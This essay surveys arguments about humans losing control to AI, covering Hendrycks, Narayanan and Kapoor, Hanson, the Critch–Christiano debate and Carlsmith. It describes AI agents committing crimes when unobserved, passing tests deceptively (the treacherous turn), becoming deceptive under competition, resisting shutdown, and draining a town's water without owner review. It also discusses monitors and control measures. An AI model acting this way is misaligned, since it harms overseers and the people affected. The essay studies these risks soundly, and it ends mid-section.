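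Natural selection requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (*variation*), later versions must tend to resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some variants must spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). Retention doesn't require exact copying. AI systems already seem to meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers base new models on old ones or reuse their data and designs, and successful products attract more users and more imitators. AI generations could also be very short, so AI systems might evolve a great deal within a human lifetime.

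Hendrycks illustrates the danger with two companies that place different limits on their AI agents. One tells its agent not to break the law, and the other, which is less responsible, tells its agent not to get caught. The agents behave alike most of the time, but the second can also commit profitable crimes when nobody would notice, so it makes more money and other companies copy it. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour systems that are hard to switch off because too much depends on them.

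Many animals cooperate, so selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons for cooperation would lead AI systems to help one another rather than people. Animals often help those who can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable system. Animals also help relatives, and AI systems are more closely related to each other than to humans. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better without people in it. An AI system might still be kind because it had reasoned its way to morality, though Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to rely on that. The system might find that the correct morality doesn't favour humans, or it might know what was right and do something else.

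The three conditions are easy to meet, and the outcome can still be good. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Internet Explorer lost users to Chrome because it was slow and insecure, and people ended up with better browsers. What selection favours depends on who does the selecting and what they can see. Customers can easily tell that a browser is slow, but they might never find out that their AI agent was breaking the law on their behalf. So his argument is strongest for harms that buyers can't detect, or don't mind because someone else suffers them.

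Some experimental evidence supports this. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so a large percentage may mean little if disinformation was rare to begin with, and real customers might eventually abandon a seller who lied to them. But the results show that rewarding a model for winning can make it less honest, and that instructing it to be truthful may not prevent this.

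War could push people to accept risks they fully understand. In one of Hendrycks's examples, military leaders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly be defeated if only the enemy does it. They might rationally take the risk. If both sides reason this way and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither side has gained an advantage.

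### Displacement, waste and worthless lives

Writers in this tradition often fail to distinguish between three outcomes that can occur separately. Machines might displace people, competitors might waste their resources on competing, or whoever comes after us might have lives that aren't worth living.

Opinions differ most about machines displacing people. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. In his view, the world of the Mindless Outsourcers would be worthless because nobody in it is conscious, but this objection wouldn't apply to a world of happy, conscious machines. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber goes further and finds beauty in humanity being one step towards something more complex. Hendrycks finds such views alarming and thinks their holders confuse evolution with progress. He adds that even someone who cared only about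 filling the universce with digital life should want to be careful, because a slower start would lose at most a few galaxies a year, while a mistake could lose everything. The Production Web certainly displaces people, but the scenario leaves open whether its machines have any experiences, so it isn't clear how much else is lost.

Resources can go to waste while people remain in charge and enjoy their lives. If two rival states each raise military spending from 5% to 30% of their budgets, neither may be safer, and both have less to spend on hospitals. A treaty could end this waste, and much of the harm with it, unless the race had used up something irreplaceable. Machines could waste resources in the same way. Hendrycks fears that evolution could lock AI systems into permanent conflict, which would be bad for them too if they can suffer.

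Bostrom fears worthless lives most, but he doesn't object to unconscious machines as such. Robots that owned property and felt nothing could even benefit conscious beings if they made more resources available to them. The danger is that such machines take over the resources conscious beings live on. Keeping machines out of power wouldn't remove the danger altogether, because biological humans who had to work every waking hour to keep up with their rivals would also be living in the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario.

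## The view that control will hold, or that losing it need not be a catastrophe

The accounts so far mostly assume that people could well lose control and that this would be a disaster. Some writers reject the first assumption because they expect institutions, public resistance or ordinary cooperation to keep people in charge. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the second because he thinks the future was always going to belong to descendants with strange values, whether or not they were machines.

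### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that control will hold. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades.

Narayanan explained the delay in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, early users try the products, and finally organisations restructure around them. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around assembly lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks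 this last stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulations that follow them, to keep adoption slow in high-stakes work.

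Narayanan and Kapoor divide the danger into two steps: AI systems become capable enough to gain power, and then people lose control of them. Nick Bostrom and others who fear a takeover doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power. A company can give an AI system access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, have simpler systems monitor it, and install a circuit breaker. They don't want a person to have to approve every action, because either that person will start approving everything without checking or the company will lose business to a less careful rival. People who fear ruinous competition agree with them on this point.

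They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking machines. Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who decide where the load goes but don't lift it. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. Even if AI did that third instantly, the job would still take two thirds as long, because someone has to decide what to build and answer for the result. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) add that researchers can choose to build AI that helps people do more, and that too much research now aims to replace people.

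People also have to check AI because it is unreliable. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail at any task without warning, so someone would have to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

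### How far the normal-technology view reaches

Slow adoption is a good reply to stories in which AI transforms the world in two years, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. The critical post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

The blogger theahura (2026) says in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. Another critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, points out that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they would move to once machines did that too.

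Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who use AI will usually do at least as well as AI working alone, because knowledge and tools limit human performance more than biology does. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human player with an AI partner can hardly do better than follow its advice. If most important work turns out to be like chess, human checking will become a formality. To make their view testable, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not clearly refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

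Narayanan and Kapoor also think firms have good reasons to stay in control. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But it is much harder to show that a social media feed harmed someone than to blame a crash on a car, and they concede that market pressure and regulators have done a poor job with social media. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media. Their optimism is therefore weakest on harms that buyers don't notice or don't suffer themselves, which is where Dan Hendrycks's argument is strongest.

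They argue similarly that a government that allows unsafe AI will mostly hurt its own citizens, as one that allows unsafe nuclear power stations does. They therefore see no obvious reason for countries to race to lower standards. However, they leave out military AI, which is a large omission because armies are central to many scenarios in which humans lose control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Bostrom's treacherous turn that organisations test a system on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. Bostrom's hostile system would pass those tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to catch it lying, and strengthen the defences around it. These methods may work, but they depend on the checkers keeping up with the systems they check.

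Their later writing keeps the main argument and adds warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that even AI that improved itself would face limits it could not remove by redesigning itself, such as the time regulators and organisations take to change. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the view holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also said that a world in which AI owned and ran companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that people who treat AI agents as black boxes will gradually give up control. He shares much of the worry about gradual disempowerment but thinks people can still refuse to go along with it.

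In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to change. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences throughout society, because they doubt anyone can keep dangerous models from spreading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote, though newer models may do better.

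The view would be less plausible if hospitals, courts and power companies quickly handed important decisions to AI without real supervision and then did better than their more cautious rivals. It would also be less plausible if AI became as good as people at checking AI, since firms would then have little reason to keep their human checkers.

### Conflict and resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička pays more attention to angry people than Narayanan and Kapoor do, who rely mainly on firms and regulators. He objects that nothing in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario slows the damage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he extends this objection to gradual disempowerment as Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe it, and describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

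People react to what they believe AI is doing, rightly or wrongly. If a company sacks workers because its managers made bad decisions, but the public thinks AI was the cause, people will be angry at AI. Beliefs can also help to make themselves true. For example, if investors are convinced that AI will replace lawyers, they will fund legal AI, and students may avoid law school.

Such beliefs matter more once people organise around them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later smashed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals threatened by AI may organise better than earlier workers did. But people whose jobs depend on the AI industry could organise too, and he imagines a long struggle between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

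Early decisions can also be hard to undo. In 1846, Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks by setting a standard. The Union's victory in the American Civil War helped make the same width standard in the United States, which had used more than twenty others. Choices that AI companies make now, such as whether to let anyone download their models, could have similarly lasting effects.

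Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because countries will make different choices. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls its use in other ways. A possible answer, found in Paul Christiano's story, is that countries that hold back may fall behind and lose their influence anyway.

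The last mechanism is psychological. Jedlička cites a study in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak but offered touch and warmth. People who grow up with AI companions may defend them politically. Others may find AI controlling and feel *reactance*, the urge to recover a freedom that seems threatened.

Together, these mechanisms could produce what he calls a *social singularity*, the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of vastly superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect AI. This could happen before any such AI exists. A prediction that AI will take over might even prove false because it frightens people into preventing the takeover.

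Jedlička gives good reasons to expect upheaval, but he does not promise safety, and humans could still lose control. Governments might crush a revolt and end up more firmly in control. He admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that societies which escaped past dangers may have been lucky. An advanced AI system might also foresee unrest and steer it. Some of his mechanisms could speed up a loss of control, because lock-in makes mistakes harder to reverse and attachment to AI gives it human defenders. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need.

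Jedlička's theory is hard to refute because it allows for many calm years before a sudden eruption. The best test is probably what happens in places where many people have already lost work or independence to AI. If they don't organise, or if large protests in several countries fail to change how AI is used, the passive societies in the stories he criticises will look realistic. The political backlash that Narayanan mentioned in 2026 is mild evidence for Jedlička's theory.

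### How people escape multipolar traps

Scott Alexander's critics reply that people get out of multipolar traps all the time. In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. If every farmer installs a filter that costs $300 a month, they all earn $700. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, and before long the others switch theirs off too.

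Real farmers would meet again the following month, and they could refuse to deal with a cheat. They could also sign a contract that fines cheating. Cheating gains a farmer $299 a month, so a reliably enforced fine of $300 would be enough to stop it. Or one company could buy all the farms, and it would install the filters because it would bear the whole cost of the pollution. Rivals do sometimes merge to avoid a ruinous fight. In 2000, the company behind PayPal merged with Elon Musk's X.com, which its staff had worked 100-hour weeks to beat.

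Alexander's argument works best if competition is so fierce that any firm with a conscience goes bankrupt. Most firms face less pressure than that because they have loyal customers or a good location, and workers can often choose a job with lower pay and shorter hours. Unlike evolution, people can also look ahead and start saving a resource before it runs out. Humanity has so far escaped the fate of Alexander's starving rats, and birth rates in rich countries have fallen below two children per woman.

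Cooperation doesn't have to be perfect either. Most laws keep crime at a tolerable level without eliminating it. Countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although they have done much worse at cutting carbon emissions. Agreements seem to last when everyone accepts what the harm is, cheating is easy to spot and obeying requires little sacrifice.

AI could make these conditions harder to meet. Inspectors can see whether a fish farm has a filter, but they may not be able to tell what a piece of software will do. The rapid copying that Bostrom feared could also use up any slack. Mergers also have a drawback, since Wei Dai's story of merging AI firms ends with one AI controlling a national economy.

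Still, the critics are right that people can often escape traps that look inescapable in theory. It would count against the critics if agreements kept collapsing even though everyone understood the harm and could easily detect cheating. It would also count against them if AI companies with large profits and loyal customers dropped their safeguards as quickly as struggling ones did, because that would suggest slack gives little protection.

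### Hanson and the drift of values

Hanson's objection would still matter if all these defences failed. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he starts from the claims that human cultures vary enormously, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If culture kept up with a fiftyfold increase, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People could live alongside grandchildren who were far more powerful than them and as foreign to them as medieval peasants.

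So even without AI, he argues, the future was never going to be "aligned" with people alive today. He accepts that a sudden AI takeover would differ in some ways. The descendants would be made of metal and mathematics, the change would come faster (though he finds such speed implausible), and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the slower future, older minds might retire on their investments, though he thinks this is far from certain.

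A commenter complained that Hanson had hardly mentioned another difference, that everyone dies in the AI story. In a postscript to his essay, Hanson asks readers how sure they are that rapidly changing human descendants would spare earlier generations. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), as quoted in a forum post about the essay, he says people treat AI systems as outsiders partly out of prejudice against metal minds and partly out of fear of change.

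The main reply is that past drift happened in beings with human needs and feelings. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two debates about drift in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that biology keeps human values within limits, while an AI system could value anything. People change which foods they enjoy, for example, but still want to enjoy their food. Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought an ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and approve of much of it, which he attributed to the way human beings work.

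Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that many would be appalled by how their descendants neglect gods, elders and family lines. He also expects AI systems to inherit human values. He predicts that companies will make them act as if they share their customers' values, because that sells. He thinks people acquire values in much the same way, as adults press children to act as if they held certain values until the children do hold them.

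Grace worried about a future in which nobody feels anything and a number in a ledger keeps going up. Hanson replied that if customers want AI systems to have experiences, companies will probably provide that cheaply. Grace doubted it would be so easy, and thought people might even prefer servants who felt nothing. Hanson added that there will never be physical proof of consciousness either way.

His argument from cultural variety is not very convincing, because all those cultures belonged to one species. They show how far values can change in creatures that feel hunger and pain, but are little evidence about creatures that don't. The argument that AI will inherit human values is better, but an influence-seeking system would act as if it shared its customers' values even if it didn't. Children, unlike AI, also have human bodies and feelings that help them absorb the values they are taught.

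Even if Hanson is right that human values would have drifted just as far without AI, people who would hate both futures have reason to worry about both. Hanson also argues, in Lantz's paraphrase, that preventing the drift would be worse. A world that tightly controlled its descendants' values would have to stop them settling other stars, and would slowly decay in one solar system. He would rather have a huge civilisation with values that seem weird today. He compares controlling the future to letting engineers in 1960 decide what all later computers could be like.

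Hanson also doubts that people know what they want to preserve. Someone might accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if music survives, or even losing music if people still enjoy something difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. But people who are unsure exactly what they value can still be sure that a universe of economic growth alone would not contain it.

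Hanson's case would be weaker if experiments showed that AI systems trained to share human values drop them whenever nobody can reward or punish them. It would also be weaker if anthropologists found important values that every known culture shares and that depend on having a human body, since human values could then drift only so far, while AI values might have no such limit. But no experiment can show how much people should care about descendants who are nothing like them or, if Hanson is right about consciousness, whether those descendants feel anything.

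## Would it be enough to align each AI system with its user?

In Andrew Critch's Production Web scenario, humanity dies out even though no company intends it. His critics asked whether this could still happen if every company's AI faithfully served its owners. If it couldn't, researchers could concentrate on making each AI system do what its user wants; otherwise, they would also have to work out how to keep faithful systems with different owners from causing a disaster together.

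Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not stop a process that leads to humans losing control, and might even be harder than changing how society is organised. Similarly, it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group of friends out of walking to a restaurant than to talk one of them out of it. Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed with Critch in the comments.

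### Christiano's questions and Critch's answer

Christiano could not see at what point the companies in the story stopped serving their shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade at machine speed and produce as efficiently as it could, so its rivals would have no obvious advantage. It would then use the proceeds as its owners wished. If food and oxygen ran short, an aligned system would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board what was going wrong.

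Critch answered that by then the board would have told its automated chief executive to stop asking. At first, regular meetings let the board correct the system and keep it close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway, and alignment gradually declines. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

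Suppose an automated cement company can buy the rights to a nearby town's water supply. A rival will buy them in ten minutes if the company doesn't, and the company's board needs two days to meet. In Critch's account, the company's AI system buys the rights and pumps the water, because the board has told it to move fast and has approved similar purchases before. The board would have refused if it had been sure its rivals would too. After thousands of such purchases, the region has no drinking water.

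In Christiano's account, an aligned system might also buy the rights within ten minutes, but it knows that its owners need somewhere to live and water to drink. It can leave the town enough water, tell the board afterwards and sell the rights if the board objects, all without a meeting before the purchase. Christiano would call it a central example of misalignment if the system pumped the town dry because nobody was checking, while understanding that its owners would suffer. He would say the same of a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants.

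Critch and Christiano disagree partly about words. Critch calls the system imperfectly aligned and blames the missing deal between boards, while Christiano calls it misaligned and blames the system. But they also disagree about whether a system can act fast without departing from what its owners want. One commenter suggested that this depends on how difficult the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and competition did most of the damage, but if each one takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, it was badly misaligned to begin with.

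A simple game shows how the two remedies fit together. Suppose a company that drops its check-ins wins $4 million of business from a rival that keeps them, but its unchecked mistakes cost its owners $3 million. The company's gain or loss, in millions, is then:

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps check-ins | 0 | −4 |
| Company drops check-ins | +1 | −3 |

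Without a deal, a perfectly faithful adviser would recommend dropping the check-ins whatever the rival did. The rival's adviser would do the same, and both companies would end up $3 million worse off. Critch's remedy is an enforceable agreement, which would prevent that entire loss. Christiano's remedy is to make unchecked systems better. If their mistakes cost only $50,000, both companies would still drop their check-ins, but it would hardly matter. Another participant thought fixing either problem would make the Production Web implausible, and Critch agreed.

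Christiano's remedy works less well when the damage falls mostly on other people, as with Scott Alexander's fish farms. If a thousand companies drew on the same groundwater, an AI system that served its owner perfectly might keep pumping unless it could get the other 999 to stop. Kosoy accepted that AI systems aligned with different users could end up in such a tragedy of the commons, but she didn't think the Production Web was one, since its companies seemed to be failing their own shareholders.

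Critch also expects AI systems to make deals more easily about simple goals, such as producing more, than about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked for an example. For American and Chinese manufacturers to cooperate better than their countries do, some American companies would presumably have to share know-how with Chinese rivals, and would lose money by doing so. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That could happen, but companies that cared about people could make the same deal, so it doesn't explain why companies that don't care would win.

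The two also gave different advice to new researchers. Critch thinks the big technology companies will try hard to align their systems, so one more researcher would do more good by working on how AI-run companies and countries can bargain. He also thinks that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research that makes AI more reliable mostly leads to earlier releases. Christiano objected that companies in the Production Web accept less reliable systems to gain speed, so the required level of reliability does not seem to be fixed. He feared that companies would settle for systems that pleased the board and passed audits, and that nobody could build a research field quickly once the danger was obvious.

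### When small errors add up

Critch prefers to ask how aligned a system is rather than whether it is aligned. He thinks it is very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if each error carries over into the next step, as could happen if AI systems build their own successors. If each system keeps 99.99% of its predecessor's alignment, 99% remains after 100 generations, 37% after 10,000 and essentially nothing after a million. Errors don't compound this way when decisions are separate. A system that gets 99.99% of a million separate decisions right will make about a hundred mistakes, but the other 999,900 decisions will still be fine, so the result is catastrophic only if a single mistake can be fatal.

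Even when errors do carry over, regular correction can stop the decline. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.0001, and a review then removes just 1% of everything that has built up. The total levels off at

(1 − *c*) × *e* ÷ *c* = 0.99 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 0.0099,

where *e* is the error each step adds and *c* is the share that each review removes. Alignment would stay at about 99% however many steps there were. So even a weak review is enough, as long as the reviewers remember what they originally wanted. If each AI system judges its successor by its own slightly altered standard, nothing corrects the error and it keeps growing. The boards in Critch's story cancel just the kind of review that would prevent this, which makes his point about small errors more worrying than it would be alone.

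AI systems that are aligned enough to want to fix their remaining flaws might also correct themselves, making their successors more aligned over time. Critch doubts that this would work for more than a narrow range of systems. Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the Production Web would be very poorly aligned, because they know of options that would be much better for their owners and don't take them.

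Owners may also knowingly risk misalignment. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, imagines a faithful AI system that offers to build a successor that would let its owner win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner in a desperate race might accept. After five such gambles, the chance that the newest system is still aligned is about 59%, and a misaligned successor might not try to undo the mistake.

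### Could aligned AI arrange the cooperation?

Kosoy suggested that people might not have to solve cooperation themselves. As she understood Critch, making AI safer also makes it somewhat less capable, so competing systems will sacrifice safety unless they can agree not to. Systems able to make such agreements would serve their owners better, so companies would want them once someone knew how to build them. Kosoy replied that if each AI system does what its user wants, users can ask the first, uncooperative systems to design cooperative ones. Those first systems would also have a reason to become cooperative themselves if they saw a small chance that their rivals would do the same. She thought more research was needed, but found it plausible that aligning each system with its user would also solve cooperation.

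A small chance can be enough if the systems can make credible commitments. In the game with the two companies, suppose one system commits to keeping its check-ins only if it can verify that its rival has made the same commitment. Its company saves $3 million if the rival has, and otherwise loses only the cost of letting the rival inspect it. With a 10% chance that the rival has made the commitment, this is worth doing if inspection costs less than $300,000. But if neither system can verify what the other will do, keeping check-ins leaves a company $1 million worse off than dropping them, however likely its rival is to cooperate. So Kosoy's argument works best when verification is cheap.

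Software has an advantage here, because two programs can in principle read each other's code. But nobody can fully interpret today's AI systems, and an owner could show inspectors one system and run another.

AI systems that are better at making commitments are also better at making threats. In a cartoon from a talk by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, one self-driving car asks another whether its passenger would take over and pull aside if someone tailgated them. The second car asks why it would reveal that. The first takes this as a yes and tells the second to move aside, and they argue over who is bluffing. Both cars may be serving their passengers faithfully. Conitzer concludes that combining intelligence with value alignment "still allows game-theoretic tragedies".

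It also matters whom the AI serves. Systems that serve the boards of every cement company could cooperate very well by fixing prices at their customers' expense. Even shareholders can lose when a company does everything it can for its share price, for example if the company poisons them, as one commenter pointed out. People with no AI system, or a much weaker one, may have nobody to represent them in the negotiations. Critch fears that giving everyone a more powerful loyal assistant could speed up a society's slide toward disaster. He would rather build systems that are transparent and visibly fair to other people from the start than build ones that fit badly into society and hope they transform themselves.

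AI systems' help with cooperation might also come too late. Carl Shulman doubted the value of technical research on cooperation between AI systems, partly because aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were smart enough. But he also thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI. Kosoy's argument doesn't apply to that period, because the systems meant to design the cooperation wouldn't exist yet.

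Even if alignment succeeds, safeguards against conflict between users might not arrive in time. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which more and more people control an aligned AI as capable as a human. Whoever strikes first probably wins, so each has a reason to attack before someone else does. The essay suggests that if only a few people with similar values had such systems, they could act together to prevent this, and that the AI systems might devise better ways to cooperate. Nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another so far, but there are only nine of them, and many more people might control such an AI.

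*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, gives a reason to doubt that the first systems would be good at designing cooperation. Researchers mostly train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, but deployed systems change the world, so what they learned in training fits it less well. For example, an AI negotiator that did well against last year's opponents may do badly once they have adapted to it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. A very capable system might learn to allow for the problem, but being good at solving tasks alone is clearly not the same as being good at getting along with others.

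### Would faithful advisers keep people in power?

A similar dispute arose in 2025, when the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. He argued that people with wise and honest AI systems would ask them what was going to happen. If a new way of running a company would leave its directors powerless, their AI would tell them and they would choose another. Wanting to keep their own power would be enough, so the directors would not need to be public-spirited or coordinate with anyone. Greenblatt accepted that some people might use AI to deceive others and seize power, but some humans would then still be in control.

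One of the paper's authors answered that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. In the author's example, someone asks a wise and honest AI whether humanity is losing control. The AI agrees that it is and that the government needs massive reform, but says it can't help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and politely offers mental health advice instead. The example gives good reason to doubt that people will get advisers who are really on their side, but it doesn't show that such advisers would fail if people had them.

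Krueger went further and wrote, "I disagree that alignment solves gradual disempowerment problems." He imagined two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, he expects it to be Team A, whose people will no longer be in control.

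Greenblatt doubted that the winner would take everything and proposed a different version with two AI companies. Company A only wants its AI systems to gain power, while B wants its people to control as much as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power as A's does, let people decide later how to use it, and devote a tiny share of its resources to keeping them alive. In a winner-takes-all contest, B would win almost half the time. If alignment is not solved and B has to spend a month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time.

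The two versions differ on what it means for people to stay in charge. If people have to approve decisions as they happen, they will slow their side down, as Krueger expects. If they only need the final say over what their AI does with its gains, they lose very little time. Greenblatt's version seems more convincing for control over the long-term future, though people might struggle to use that final say well if they no longer understood what they were deciding.

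In 2021, Shulman had put a similar argument to Critch. If AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination, they would warn the leaders of the major powers, who would have strong selfish reasons to prevent it. He thought reasonably effective alignment with individual users would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%.

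Another commenter tried to describe a disaster with mostly faithful advisers, in which military AI systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats that set off a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI capable enough to be trusted with such weapons should be able to forecast this danger and warn its leaders. The commenter thought leaders might trust AI in war because it had done so well at other things. Even a well-meaning adviser can be wrong, so alignment helps most when the system can also recognise the limits of its own judgement.

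One of the paper's authors was not certain that faithful representatives would fail. The author imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or compete to make the most frightening commitments first. The author thought the main question was whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

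### What would settle the question

Experiments could help answer this. In one simulation, researchers put an AI driver trained on American traffic rules on the road with one trained on Indian rules. They crashed 77.5% of the time because they followed different conventions about who should give way. General models without this training failed only 5% of the time. Neither driver gained anything from a crash, so a shared rule would probably have fixed the problem. Cooperation is harder when each side can gain at the other's expense. El and Zou's experiment, in which competition made AI sellers more deceptive, is closer to that case and fits Critch's prediction. But El and Zou had trained the models to win over customers, so Christiano could reasonably reply that this training had made the sellers misaligned.

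A better test would start with AI agents that had served their owners faithfully through long unsupervised periods. Researchers would give each agent to a different owner and let them draw on a shared resource, like the groundwater under the cement companies. They would vary how capable the agents were, how quickly they had to act and how well they could inspect one another, without training them to cooperate. If the owners' losses fell almost to zero as the agents became more capable, even under time pressure and with imperfect inspection, that would strongly support Christiano and Kosoy. If faithful agents kept draining the groundwater, or became better at making threats than at reaching agreements, Critch would be right that alignment with each user is not enough. The test should also include townspeople who drink the water but have no agent, because the agents might reach a deal that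 suited their owners but left the town without water.

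## Do good values lose to ruthless ones?

Even if every AI system serves its owner faithfully, the owners will want different things. If ruthless owners gain power faster than decent ones, they will increasingly control the future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this danger in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He expects human workers to lose to machines at almost every job in the long run, but he doesn't think human values must lose as well. When parents hire a security guard, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. AI systems could likewise do the work while people decide what it is for. Carlsmith asks whether good values could still be a handicap in that world.

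### Two problems that look alike

Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves everyone worse off by their own standards, so all sides have a reason to sign a treaty. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races like this, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep.

A treaty doesn't help against a rival who wants the outcome it is meant to prevent. In Scott Alexander's example, the fish farmers would all sign a contract that made everyone filter their waste, but a farmer who enjoyed polluting the lake would refuse. The others would have to defeat this farmer, contain the damage or keep such people from buying farms. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't distinguish clearly enough between the problem of coordinating willing rivals and the problem of rivals who want the harm.

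Races that everyone wants to stop may still be harder to end than he suggests. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. They value a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, but they value the civilisations whoever creates them. If a galaxy of copies is worth 1 to its owner, a million galaxies of happy civilisations are worth 1,000, so everyone is far better off if they all switch. But an owner who keeps making copies while the others switch gets about 1,001.

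Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would let people solve this through voluntary contracts, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the civilisations, to avoid paying for them. Governments that can tax everyone look more reliable than contracts.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

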